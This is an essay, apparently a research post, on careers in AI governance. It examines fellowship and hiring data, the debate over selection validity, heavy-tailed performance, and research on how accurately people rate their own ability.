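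The message reaches some people who probably shouldn't act on it. One commenter on Bergal's post had met dozens of people experienced in other worthwhile work who seemed to feel pressure to move into AI whatever their skills or interests. The commenter couldn't see why someone who had spent a decade feeding the homeless should switch. Another replied that the situation was an emergency in which many people, though not all, should drop what they were doing, and that very able people often stay out because they feel like impostors. The second commenter knew two doctors with public health backgrounds who now do exceptional work on AI risk. But like the survey, these examples include only people for whom the move worked out.

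### Whether AI will overtake the beginners

Beginners take time to train, and AI may learn their work faster than they do. One commenter on Bergal's post guessed that perhaps half of the people who start studying or working on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with the best AI systems at AI research. The commenter, who expected very capable AI by 2028, would already have put less effort into recruiting complete beginners.

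Another participant replied that people in AI safety have very little of their impact through research anyway. This participant thought most of it came from helping others understand what is happening with AI, what is at stake and how the risk might be reduced, and some from building tools that help countries or companies coordinate. The first commenter agreed that the objection applied much less to policy and communications, but maintained it, arguing that newcomers who can't contribute to research are less useful to mentors and collaborators and so get fewer chances to advance. The commenter added that if newcomers' jobs consist of managing AI agents, another agent may soon be able to do that too.

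Some people need less training than the objection implies. Another reply in the discussion was that newcomers, including some university students, often start doing useful work less than a year after getting involved. This helps only if people are still needed for the work by then.

The risk of automation probably varies a great deal between jobs in AI governance. A congressional staffer is useful partly because colleagues trust them and they are present when a senator changes their mind. A junior policy researcher spends much more time reading, summarising and drafting, which AI systems already do well. An AI agent might now cover in a day much of what Ngo, in 2023, gave a newcomer six months to cover. If automation is a serious risk for newcomers, research is the riskiest kind of governance work to recommend to large numbers of them, yet it also has by far the most training places.

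## Whether the field lacks people or posts

Employers in AI governance complain that they can't find the people they need, while applicants complain that there are hardly any jobs. Both can be right. If 500 people apply for one post, the employer may find only three who could start next month and do it well, and 499 applicants will still miss out.

For an adviser, it matters why the employer thought only three applicants could do the job. If the others lack something that takes ten years to learn, another 500 beginners won't help for a long time. If many of them could also have done it but were overlooked, the field is wasting people it already has, and encouraging more to apply mostly adds to the competition for posts.

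Most of the evidence is about AI safety in general, where technical research dominates. Governance has much less data of its own.

### Places on governance fellowships

The best figures on AI governance come from GovAI, whose three-month fellowships are a common way into the field. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), applications rose from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025. GovAI hosted 81 fellows in 2025 (the director's note at the front of the report gives 74), or about one for every 220 applications.

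Competition didn't get worse, though, because GovAI increased its places by 125 per cent. The same calculation gives about 270 applications for each place in 2024. These ratios are rough, since GovAI recruits months ahead and some people who applied in 2025 wanted places in 2026. GovAI planned to host around 100 fellows in 2026.

About 60 per cent of GovAI's alumni have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the rest are in graduate school, temporary roles or other fields, including AI safety more broadly. Getting a fellowship therefore looks like the hardest step, although GovAI chose these people from thousands of applicants and some would have found such a job anyway. GovAI itself has few longer posts. In 2025 it supported 15 Research Scholars, who stay for a year, and it aimed for 18 to 20 in 2026.

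The think tank IAPS is also expanding its fellowship. It expects up to 45 fellows in spring 2027 (*AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*), compared with 28 listed for 2026 (*2026 AI Policy Fellows*) and 29 for 2025, as counted by the reference site Longterm Wiki (2026). Longterm Wiki also gives a number of applicants for 2025, but its own check found nothing on the IAPS list to support it. Horizon's 2025 cohort of 27 fellows was its largest until then, according to Longterm Wiki's entry on Horizon. Neither Horizon nor ERA, which runs a research fellowship with a governance track, seems to publish applicant numbers.

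Pivotal, a nine-week research fellowship in London, typically accepts around 3 per cent of applicants and says similar programmes accept 1 to 5 per cent. Its summer 2026 cohort has about 25 fellows, which implies roughly 800 applicants. These figures cover technical and policy research together, so we can't tell from them how hard it is to get a governance place.

For governance as a whole, there are only estimates of how many people finish fellowships each year. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, found roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy roles, and guessed that the number who finish them each year is in the mid-hundreds. That may overstate the number of new people, because adding up cohorts counts some people twice. At least five of the 28 IAPS fellows in 2026 had already been through another AI safety or governance programme.

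Fellowships differ in whether they lack qualified applicants or places. Zurek found that at least a few governance programmes admitted fewer people than they had room for, perhaps because too few applicants met the basic requirements. IAPS says its cohort size will depend on the quality of applicants. Horizon, however, turns away people it would like to keep in the field. According to *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026), the best unsuccessful applicants to Horizon's Career Accelerator get an expenses-paid workshop in Washington, $400 in credit for application reviews and a place on lists of promising candidates, which suggests that Horizon considers them suitable.

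### Hiring across AI safety

The most detailed recent account of job hunting comes from two people who were trying to move into AI safety from other careers. In 2026 they interviewed 18 experienced professionals who were seriously trying to join the field, and 7 people who led organisations or worked on finding and developing talent. The professionals had an average of 15 years' experience, in areas such as law, government and technology. Thirteen interviewees described the move as the most complicated career change they had made.

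One organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects position. Another employer routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who seemed "immediately qualified to advance". But interviewees also described posts that stayed empty for months.

These accounts can both be true. The interviewers don't say that the employer with 20 promising candidates also had an empty post, so it may have filled every vacancy. Candidates can also be good enough to advance but not good enough for the job, and some disappointed at the next stage. One organisation found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. A recruiter had phoned applicants who couldn't talk about the experience on their CVs.

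The sample is small and lopsided. Most of the professionals were people who responded to the interviewers' previous article about how hard it is for people like them to get in, so people with a grievance were probably more likely to take part. The interviewers didn't separate those who had found work from those who were still looking. Only seven people spoke for the other side. The interviews also cover AI safety in general. They show that these problems exist somewhere in the field, but give little idea of how common they are in governance.

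A count of vacancies makes the outlook for beginners look worse. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 open roles, taken directly from the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6 per cent, or about four jobs, were open to early-career applicants, meaning that the title included a word such as "intern", "fellow" or "junior", or that the stated minimum experience was no more than two years. Explicitly senior titles, such as Director or Chief of Staff, made up 46 per cent.

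The remaining jobs, nearly half the total, had titles that didn't indicate seniority. Only 11 of the 69 descriptions named a minimum number of years (the median was four), so a beginner could perhaps have applied for some of the others. AIS Hiring Snapshot suggests that entry is, if anything, harder than its figure implies, because employers fill many senior jobs without advertising them. Counting those jobs would lower the junior share, but it wouldn't make the four junior jobs harder to get. The count also leaves out congressional offices and government agencies, where many governance careers begin.

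A commenter on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* argued that if employers get 300 to 500 applicants for each position, they can take the best one and pass over many others who are about as capable. Some of those people eventually find work in other fields because they need a job.

### What governance employers have asked for

In 2023, Sam Clarke interviewed a few people hiring for AI governance roles at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies. All wanted people for policy development, the work of producing concrete proposals for what a government or company should do. Opportunities to influence policy were coming up more often, and few people could do the work. A policy developer has to judge whether a policy would do more good than harm and know which officials would need to do what to put it into effect. People who are good at one are often not good at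 the other.

Some of the employers also told Clarke that junior researchers could put too much effort into learning who was working on what in AI governance, which is easy to pick up later. They said juniors could also neglect writing and basic factual knowledge, such as how the US has regulated cybersecurity.

Employers now talk more about jobs outside research. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* lists operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and policy engagement professionals among the roles most in demand. GovAI started the track in 2026 for people with such experience. Clarke's think tanks and companies already wanted people who could build support for a policy, so the change is partly one of emphasis. Still, GovAI is itself an employer in governance, so its list gives some support to Kairos's argument about generalists.

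Nobody seems to have repeated Clarke's exercise. Zurek, who searched for everything published on hiring needs over about three years, still found it by far the most comprehensive public account of governance, but warned that it might be out of date. Some newer, unpublished data points to a need for experienced political operators and for people who combine technical and policy knowledge. Zurek described the amount of public information about governance organisations' hiring needs as "close to zero". An adviser who tells students that governance has a talent shortage therefore relies largely on private conversations.

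### Missing senior skills

One explanation for the competing complaints is that the field has plenty of beginners and too few experienced people. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Most of the discussion concerned technical work. For governance, the main shortage was of people with both policy knowledge and direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. They could look that up, but officials also learn when to push a proposal and how to get it through a bureaucracy, which is hard to learn from reading.

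IAPS's choice of fellows suggests the same. Ten of its 28 fellows in 2026 were senior fellows, up from five of 29 in 2025. The 2026 senior fellows included a former Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of the Army and a British diplomat with a decade in the Foreign Office. The cohort also included a second-year undergraduate, so experience helped but was not required.

This is the best-supported explanation for governance, but it can't be quite right, because many experienced applicants can't get in. Employers seem to lack people who have experience and also understand AI and care about its risks. Zurek had heard that employers filling senior operations posts mostly have to choose between committed juniors and experienced people who don't share the mission.

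How much this matters depends on how fast an outsider can learn. Earlier in 2026, the two interviewers had spoken to a smaller group of employers, mostly in governance and fieldbuilding. Several thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. The employers disagreed about research managers, who may need to know the research itself. If outsiders can learn that quickly, employers should hire them more often and teach them about AI safety themselves.

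A beginner can't replace ten years' experience with another course, but they can start getting the right kind of experience. A junior job or internship in a legislature or agency is probably more useful than another policy paper written alone. Similarly, employers told Teichman that they preferred training programmes that place people inside real policy work to those that set isolated projects.

An experienced official should look first for employers who need that experience now. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) mentions that Horizon has a separate AI Rapid Response Fellowship for people with government or policy experience. It places them in executive branch offices as soon as possible, while the ordinary fellowship begins with three months of part-time training.

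### Too few managers and mentors

Teichman's explanation was that organisations can't take on juniors because nobody has time to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only so many people before the quality suffers, even if there is money to hire more. Employers therefore look for people who need hardly any supervision and pass over those who would be good after a year's training.

This finding was mainly about technical organisations and fits governance less well, though there are some signs of the same problem. When Clarke spoke to the research organisation Rethink Priorities in 2023, it had only recently hired a research manager, and the lack of one had held back the growth of its governance team. GovAI planned to add a research manager in 2026. But GovAI also more than doubled its fellowship places in a year when its staff grew by about a third. It could do so partly because some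 supervisors come from outside its staff, as they do at IAPS. Supervising someone for three months is a much smaller commitment than managing them for three years, though, so a shortage of managers may still limit the number of permanent junior jobs.

A lack of supervisors also explains only part of what employers and applicants report. It is a good reason for an employer not to create junior posts, which fits the count of vacancies, but it doesn't explain why an employer would leave a senior post empty, since a senior recruit could supervise others.

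If supervision is the constraint, a beginner choosing between two offers should ask who would read their drafts and how often. A large government department with a proper training scheme may be a better start than a small AI nonprofit where everyone is too busy to supervise them. The supervisor's opinion also matters when the beginner applies for later jobs. Employers told MATS Research that the best evidence about a candidate was having worked with them, or a strong recommendation from a colleague they trusted.

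Experienced professionals who planned to retrain as researchers should consider managing researchers instead. Zurek notes that a good research manager needn't be a great researcher. Pivotal was recruiting research managers when it advertised its summer 2026 fellowship.

### Cautious hiring

Seven of the experienced professionals thought employers were hiring conservatively and questioned whether this still served the field. One went through eight stages in eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total, for a job managing a small team. Interviewees also reported that some employers openly preferred to leave a post empty rather than risk hiring the wrong person. By contrast, a technology professional said that in the best hiring processes at big tech companies, the first candidate who met all the criteria received an immediate offer.

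Some caution in hiring is reasonable, because a bad hire in a team of six uses up supervision that the team barely has and, in a public-facing policy job, can damage other people's work too. But an employer who expects very powerful AI within a few years should also consider the work that won't get done if the post is empty for eight months. Someone who had worked in highly regulated financial firms commented that people there largely accept bad hires as a normal part of business and see an unfilled position as the bigger risk.

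Outsiders can't easily tell whether governance employers are too selective, because rejected candidates never did the job. The empty fellowship places are harder to justify. A fellow who disappoints leaves after three months, so the programme can take more chances than an employer filling a permanent post.

Because employers are cautious, beginners will usually do better with fellowships and temporary work than with permanent jobs. Experienced professionals can also propose a short contract, though one interviewee had offered to work for free and still met high barriers. A single application can take most of a year, so anyone with a family to support should hesitate to resign before they have an offer.

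### Signals that employers cannot read

Employers may also turn down good candidates whose CVs they can't interpret. Three organisations told the two interviewers that they struggled to assess credentials from outside the field, and nine candidates didn't know which signals mattered. Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that in practice tested whether a candidate had been to the right events, taken part in the right programmes and picked up the vocabulary. Such questions may rule out a career civil servant who cares just as much about AI risk but has done none of these things.

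The governance employers Clarke interviewed in 2023 gave little weight to this kind of inside knowledge. Either hiring has changed since then, or employers judge governance researchers by different criteria than they use for the managers and operations staff now trying to enter AI safety.

Governance employers say they need people with government experience, but several people told a public health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. They said this in conversation, sometimes about particular projects, and they may not have been involved in governance at all. Still, an official who heard this a few times could easily conclude that the field was closed to them.

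Referrals hide the problem from employers. An organisation that can always hire people its staff know has little reason to learn how to assess a stranger's CV. In the earlier round of interviews, the leader of a small research organisation said finding operations staff was not a major worry, having filled the last vacancy through a personal recommendation.

Testing people on the work itself helps. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* has no strict degree requirements. Some applicants take a 20-minute test of abstract reasoning after the written application, and those who reach the second round do a paid work test. IAPS sets a written task before its live interview. But tests can go wrong, and one account described a work test that focused on different skills from those in the job description.

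One interviewee suggested copying the former Presidential Management Fellowship, in which graduates in any subject took a single national assessment. Those who passed could approach any federal agency and had two paid years to see whether the work suited them. The federal government could arrange this because it was the only employer, but AI governance has dozens of employers, who would first have to agree on what to test.

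In the meantime, beginners need work that a stranger can judge quickly. The letters collected for *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* often advise people to publish their work. A short, careful analysis of one policy question would also show the writing ability that, according to Clarke, employers found lacking.

The same advice can be frustrating for someone in mid-career. One professional with a decade in product development was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what would count. Such a person may do better on an applied track, with a supervisor whom governance employers already know. IAPS designed its applied track partly for people from government, operations and grantmaking who want to turn existing skills into AI policy experience. It pays senior fellows $24,000 for the three months, which would be a pay cut for many of them.

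## How much people differ, and whether advisers can tell in advance

An adviser who recommends AI governance only to exceptional people often has to judge them before they have done any of the work, whereas an employer can set a work test first. Being this selective makes sense only if people differ greatly in how well they would do the work and advisers can see the difference in advance. Psychologists have studied both questions, but mostly in other occupations, so applying their results to AI governance involves some guesswork.

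### How unequal output is

Personnel psychologists long assumed that performance at work follows a normal distribution. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, tested this on 198 samples totalling 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They measured performance by counts such as journal articles, award nominations and terms in office, and checked whether a normal or a Pareto curve fitted the counts better. A Pareto curve has a much longer tail and describes, for example, land ownership when a fifth of the population owns four-fifths of the land.

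The Pareto curve usually fit the data much better than the normal curve. A normal curve predicts that about 35 of 25,006 agriculture researchers would publish ten or more papers in the field's top five journals over nine and a half years, but 460 did. It also predicts that at most 13 members of the US House of Representatives would ever have served more than 13 terms, but 173 had.

Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that these extreme results may come from how performance was measured. They listed seven conditions a measure must meet before it can show how job performance is distributed. For example, it must reflect what people do and add up many separate actions. A Grammy nomination instead reflects a decision by judges, and most musicians never get one.

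The choice of people matters too, because O'Boyle and Aguinis included only researchers with at least one paper in a top journal and musicians with at least one nomination, which left out everyone who had tried and achieved neither. Even if talent across a whole profession is normally distributed, the distribution at its top end is lopsided, with many people just above the cut-off and fewer further up. Marritt, in *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think*, calls this the key demonstration in the reply.

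In basketball, how much players seem to differ depends on the measure. O'Boyle and Aguinis used career points, while Beck, Beatty and Sackett used points per minute on court, which have no heavy tail. Better players get more minutes and more seasons, so a modest advantage per minute becomes a large one over a career. Both measures are valid, but an adviser who wants to know how much someone will eventually contribute needs the equivalent of the career total, which is harder to predict.

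The samples of politicians are the closest to AI governance, but they are weak evidence. The normal curve fitted better in 11 of the 42 political samples. The measure was time in office or the number of elections won, and someone with a safe seat can win many elections without achieving much.

Daniel and Todd's literature review, *How much does performance differ between people?*, instead looks at how much of the total the best people produce, partly because Daniel and Todd doubted the statistical methods in the psychologists' dispute. In jobs like cooking, the top 1 per cent account for 3.7 per cent of output. Among scientists with long careers, the top 1 per cent write 4.0 per cent of the papers and receive 7.2 per cent of the citations. Among founders backed by the startup investor Y Combinator, the top 1 per cent hold more than 80 per cent of the equity. Output in jobs like cooking is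 normally distributed and the other three distributions are heavy-tailed, but the top 1 per cent's share of scientific papers is much closer to their share of output in cooking than to their share of startup equity.

Complex professional jobs probably fall in between. In jobs such as medicine, the standard deviation of output is nearly half the average, compared with about a third in jobs like cooking. Daniel and Todd could not work out the top performers' share of output in the complex jobs, because the underlying study reported only that the distribution did not look normal.

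80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), Todd's summary of the review, says that heavy-tailed performance is more likely when the work is complex and autonomous, when output has no ceiling and when success brings further success. This suggests that performance varies more in some AI governance jobs than in others. Any number of officials can read a policy report or copy a model law, so a few researchers and advocates might well account for much of the total output. Even a very good programme manager can run only a limited number of programmes.

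### Luck and accumulated advantage

Past results can be very unequal even when everyone is equally able, just as a lottery has a few huge winners even though every ticket has the same chance.

Early luck can also make careers more unequal, because it can bring more success later. Suppose 1,024 equally able policy researchers each have ten chances of a lucky break over a career, such as publishing a report in the week that a senator introduces a bill on its subject. Each chance has a 50 per cent probability of coming off, and each break doubles the researcher's readership, since people who liked one report look out for the next. The typical researcher gets five breaks and ends with 32 times as many readers as at the start. About eleven researchers get nine or ten breaks and end with at least 512 times as many. This 1 per cent or so of the group has a tenth of the total readership, which is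 a heavier tail than the one for scientists' citations.

By the end, they have a real advantage, and a think tank might sensibly hire one of them for it. But no adviser could have identified them at the start, when most people ask for advice.

Differences in ability can also produce a heavy tail. Suppose a task has ten steps and fails if any one goes wrong. Someone who gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes 60 per cent of these tasks, while someone who gets each right 90 per cent of the time completes 35 per cent. Economists call this O-ring production, after the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. If policy work is like this, small differences in ability matter a lot, though an adviser still has to detect them.

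The best evidence that anyone can predict who will do well comes from science. Daniel and Todd rely mainly on work by Roberta Sinatra and colleagues, who in 2016 studied 2,887 physicists with long careers. Their model treats the citations to each paper as the product of the scientist's ability and luck. Luck mattered more for any single paper, but it largely averaged out over a career, so scientists' total citations differed mainly because of ability. A scientist's first 20 papers predicted their later citation record reasonably well.

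A student who asks about AI governance has no such record. Policy work may also offer only a few big opportunities in a career, perhaps too few for luck to average out.

In mathematics, a contest for school pupils gives an earlier signal of talent. Each extra point at the International Mathematical Olympiad is associated with 4.5 per cent more citations later, so ten extra points go with about 55 per cent more. But the contest is extremely hard and has a lot in common with the work it predicts, and no similar test exists for persuading a committee to adopt a reporting rule.

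Daniel and Todd's best guess was that predicted performance is often heavy-tailed in complex work without a ceiling on output. They called this "debatable rather than conclusively established", and the review made them slightly less confident in it. They also argued that people who are unsure should lean towards assuming a heavy tail, because a mixture of a heavy-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution is still heavy-tailed. That is right about the group as a whole, but it doesn't help an adviser decide who belongs in the tail.

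What a heavy tail means for one person is also easy to exaggerate. Scientists at the 90th percentile for citations have only about 1.5 times as many as those at the 80th. 80,000 Hours suggests that moving from the 80th to the 90th or 95th percentile, by switching to a path that fits better, could multiply someone's expected output several times, but gains that large need a field where output is more unequal than citations are.

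### How well employers predict performance

Employers have been trying to predict who will be a good worker for over a century, and psychologists have measured how well they do it. The usual measure is selection validity, the correlation between a score given before hiring and later job performance. A correlation of 0 means the score is useless, and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly.

The standard estimates used to come from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) revised them, mostly downwards. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the old and new estimates side by side.

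| Method | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

If scores and performance are jointly normal, these numbers imply that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen applicants would be the better performer about 64 per cent of the time with a structured interview, in which every candidate gets the same planned questions. With an unstructured interview, the figure would be about 56 per cent.

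Validities also vary a lot around the averages. For structured interviews, the middle 80 per cent run from 0.18 to 0.66, partly because some employers design their interviews much more carefully than others. For unstructured interviews, they run from about 0 to 0.4.

Employers can do better by combining methods. On the new estimates, a weighted combination of six methods, including a structured interview, a cognitive test and an integrity test, reaches 0.61. However, some of the best single methods are not much use with beginners. A work sample or job knowledge test only measures skills that someone already has, and Sackett and colleagues note that neither suits entry-level jobs that people learn after being hired.

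### The dispute over range restriction

Not everyone accepts the new figures, and the disagreement is mainly about range restriction. Suppose a firm tests all its applicants and hires the top-scoring half. It then sees how well those people do the job, but not how well the rest would have done. The scores of the people it hired are only 60 per cent as spread out as those of all applicants, so the correlation between score and performance is weaker among them than it would have been among all applicants. Researchers therefore correct it upwards, and in this example the usual correction raises it by about two-thirds.

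But in about 80 per cent of studies, researchers test existing employees whom the firm chose in some other way, perhaps by interview. Hiring by interview narrows the range of test scores only if people who interview well also tend to do well on the test. Sackett and colleagues found no correlation above about 0.5 between two different selection methods. At 0.5, the spread of test scores shrinks by a tenth at most, unless the firm hired fewer than one applicant in ten. Earlier researchers had applied the large correction to all the studies. Sackett and colleagues made no correction where they had no sound basis for estimating one.

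Critics replied that a restriction still matters when it is small or its size is unknown. Cucina and Hayes (2023) argue that several paradoxes arise if cognitive tests predict performance less well than psychologists had thought. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the new ranking "flawed and misleading". They argue that, without proper corrections, one method may look better than another only because earlier hiring had narrowed its scores less. Cognitive tests would clearly be at risk of being underrated in this way, since employers already favour people with good degrees.

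Sackett's team defended its position in *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems*, appealing to the standard correction formulas. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, the team denied opposing corrections in general and said it endorses them when researchers have the necessary information. Some later evidence supports the team's position. Fine (2025) found no significant difference in validity between applicants and incumbents at two large financial institutions, though the samples were of consumers, not staff. The debate continued in September 2025, when Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues published *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

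Newer data suggest a low validity, at least for cognitive tests. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, totalling 40,740 people, and found a corrected validity of 0.22. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates*, found that the validity of these tests has fallen sharply over time. They attribute this to employers increasingly using degrees as a stand-in for intelligence, which makes the applicants for a given job more alike than they used to be. The same is probably true of people who ask for advice about AI governance, many of whom went to selective universities, so an adviser who is impressed by how clever one of them seems may be noticing something that most of the others share.

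### Why a single call probably predicts less well

An advising call most resembles an unstructured interview, but 0.19 is probably too high an estimate of its validity. An interviewer knows which job the candidate would do, while an adviser has to guess how someone would do in a field that includes congressional offices, think tanks and training programmes, often before the person has chosen between them. The validity studies also measure how well people do a job, usually through ratings at work, whereas the adviser wants to predict a whole career, which luck affects much more.

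Advisers also get little feedback. An adviser who talks the right person out of the field will probably never know, and may keep trusting the hunch behind the mistake, whereas an employer who hires the wrong person finds out within months.

A call has some advantages. The adviser has usually read an application or a CV beforehand, and someone who wants advice has less reason to exaggerate than someone who wants a job, unless they are hoping for a referral. Advisers could also ask everyone the same questions about things they have done and score each answer, as in a structured interview. Spending more time on what the person enjoys might help too. The 2022 revision raised the validity of measured interests from 0.10 to 0.24, well above the figure for years of experience, although the results vary a lot between studies.

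### What an adviser's filter would catch

Even a good assessment misses most of the best people. Suppose that 1,000 people ask about AI governance, and an adviser recommends it to the 100 who make the best impression. Suppose also that the 50 who would do the work best (the top 5 per cent) count as exceptional, and that the adviser's assessment and later performance are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.4. That is about the correlation a structured interview achieves, and it is optimistic for a call.

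In standard deviations from the average, the cut-off for the top 10 per cent by assessment is 1.28, and the cut-off for the top 5 per cent by performance is 1.64. With a correlation of 0.4 between the two, someone who would perform 2 standard deviations above average will get an assessment of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 on average. Individual assessments vary around that figure with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.4²), or about 0.92. To reach 1.28, this person's assessment has to be 0.48 higher than expected, which is 0.52 of those standard deviations and has a chance of about 30 per cent.

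More generally, someone whose performance would be p gets a recommendation with probability Φ((0.4p − 1.28) / 0.92), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The average probability for everyone with p above 1.64 is 31 per cent. The adviser therefore recommends the path to 15 or 16 of the 50 exceptional people and steers the other 34 or so elsewhere. Those 15 or 16 are about 16 per cent of the 100 people who get the recommendation.

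The same method works for other correlations:

| Correlation | Exceptional people who get the recommendation | Exceptional people among those recommended |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (names drawn at random) | 10% | 5% |
| 0.19 (unstructured interview) | 18% | 9% |
| 0.29 | 24% | 12% |
| 0.40 | 31% | 16% |
| 0.51 (structured interview, 1998 estimate) | 40% | 20% |
| 0.61 (six methods combined) | 49% | 24% |

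The figure of 0.29 is roughly the correlation between people's views of their own ability and their measured performance. The dispute over range restriction makes little difference here. Even if Schmidt and Hunter's estimate of 0.51 for structured interviews were right, an adviser who used one would still turn away six in ten of the exceptional people.

A heavy tail would leave all these percentages unchanged, as it would the odds of winning a post, but it would make the filter more useful. Suppose output is log-normal and the top 1 per cent produce 9 per cent of the total, a slightly heavier tail than for citations. At a correlation of 0.4, the 100 recommended people would produce about 19 per cent of what all 1,000 could have produced. With a normal distribution and the spread reported for jobs such as medicine, they would produce about 13 per cent.

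The adviser's mistakes also lose more output in the log-normal case. The 50 exceptional people would account for about a quarter of all output, and the adviser would have reached only those who produce about a third of that quarter.

Even this estimate probably overstates how well an adviser can predict success. It combines a heavy tail, which researchers find when they count citations or prizes, with a correlation that comes mostly from ratings of ordinary job performance. If much of the tail is due to luck, an assessment that predicts ratings fairly well could still predict poorly who ends up in the tail.

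Unlike an employer filling one post, an adviser can recommend the path to any number of people. If the adviser in the example recommended it to the top 300 instead of the top 100, the advice would reach 63 per cent of the exceptional people. Only about one in ten of those 300 would be exceptional, so the case for recommending it so widely depends on what the others would lose by trying.

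## How accurately people judge their own ability

Applicants may be able to judge their own talent even if an adviser can't reliably do so after one call. They have seen their own work for years, and they know where their CVs make them look better than they are. 80,000 Hours relies on readers being able to judge their own fit when it tells them that a career may be their best option if they are well suited to it.

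### How closely self-ratings track performance

*Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses that compared people's ratings of their own ability with a test score, a grade or a supervisor's opinion. The abilities included sport, languages, medicine and office work. The average correlation was 0.29.

If self-ratings and performance are jointly normal, a correlation of 0.29 means that, of two randomly chosen people, the one with the higher self-rating performs better about 59 per cent of the time. A person whose self-rating is at the 90th percentile would typically perform at about the 64th percentile, and roughly one in three such people would perform below average.

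People judge some abilities much better than others. The correlation between self-ratings and measured performance was 0.63 for competence in a language, where learners get constant feedback and answers are clearly right or wrong. It was only 0.09 for nonverbal skills such as telling from someone's face whether they are lying, probably because people rarely find out whether they guessed correctly. Self-ratings were also more accurate for specific abilities than broad ones (0.28 against 0.18), for familiar tasks than unfamiliar ones (0.32 against 0.26) and for simple tasks than very complex ones (0.32 against 0.20). Some of these comparisons rest on only two meta-analyses, and Zell and Krizan didn't test whether chance could explain the gaps.

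Policy work meets almost none of these conditions. It is complex, most newcomers have never done it, and feedback is slow and unclear. When a bill fails, a congressional staffer seldom learns whether a better memo would have saved it. For someone with no policy experience, a correlation of 0.2 is probably a better guess than 0.29, which would make their opinion of their own ability about as informative as an unstructured interview.

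*How Smart Do You Think You Are?* (Freund and Kasten, 2011) covers only cognitive ability. Across 154 correlations from 41 studies, self-estimates correlated with test scores at 0.33. If you guessed that every stranger had the average IQ of 100, your typical error would be 15 points. Asking each stranger how intelligent they were would reduce it to 14.2 points, and giving them a good IQ test would reduce it to 4.7.

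People judged their own intelligence more accurately when researchers asked them to compare themselves with a named group. The correlation between their estimates and their measured intelligence was then about 0.40, other things being equal, compared with about 0.26 when the question mentioned no one else. So "Could I edit a briefing as well as last year's fellows?" is a better question for an applicant than "Am I good enough for AI governance?"

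People were better at judging their numerical ability than their general intelligence. Freund and Kasten suggest this is because school mathematics gives pupils clear feedback. But taking the test before estimating their ability didn't reliably make people's estimates more accurate, perhaps because they usually hadn't seen their results yet. Similarly, a beginner who writes a policy memo may learn little about how good they are until somebody competent reads it.

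### The Dunning-Kruger experiments

A correlation can't show whether people generally rate themselves too high or too low. The best-known evidence on that comes from four studies of Cornell undergraduates in Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999).

In the first of Kruger and Dunning's studies, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and were scored by how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. In the second, 45 students answered 20 logic questions from a law school admissions guide, and in the third, 84 students took a grammar test. The students then guessed how they ranked among their peers, from the bottom (0) to the top (99).

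On the logic test, students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but guessed that they had scored at the 62nd. They thought they had answered 14.2 questions correctly, when they had answered 9.6. Students in the top quarter scored at the 86th percentile on average but guessed that they had scored at the 68th. The results on the other two tests were much the same.

Nearly all the students guessed that they were somewhat above average, and their guesses rose only a little with actual skill. The worst students still rated themselves slightly lower than the best students rated themselves, contrary to the common retelling that fools are more confident than experts.

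Kruger and Dunning argued that unskilled people make mistakes and can't see them, because doing a task well and noticing errors in it require the same knowledge. For example, someone needs to know grammar both to write a correct sentence and to notice an incorrect one. Psychologists call the ability to judge one's own thinking metacognition.

A few weeks after a grammar test, the best and worst students each marked five classmates' tests. The best students marked more accurately, saw that their classmates had done worse than expected, and raised their estimates of their own rank. The worst students saw equally varied work but didn't lower their estimates.

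In the fourth study, 140 students tried ten logic puzzles. A random half then read a short lesson on how to solve them, while the rest did an unrelated task. Students in the bottom quarter had solved 0.3 puzzles on average but thought they had solved 5.5. Within this group, those who read the lesson lowered their estimates from 5.3 to 1.0, while those who did the unrelated task raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

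### How the same graph can arise without any special blindness

*Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (Krueger and Mueller, 2002) offers a simpler explanation that combines two ordinary effects. The first is regression to the mean, in which people who are extreme on one measure tend to be less extreme on another that is imperfectly correlated with it. The second is that most people think they are a bit better than average, whatever their skill.

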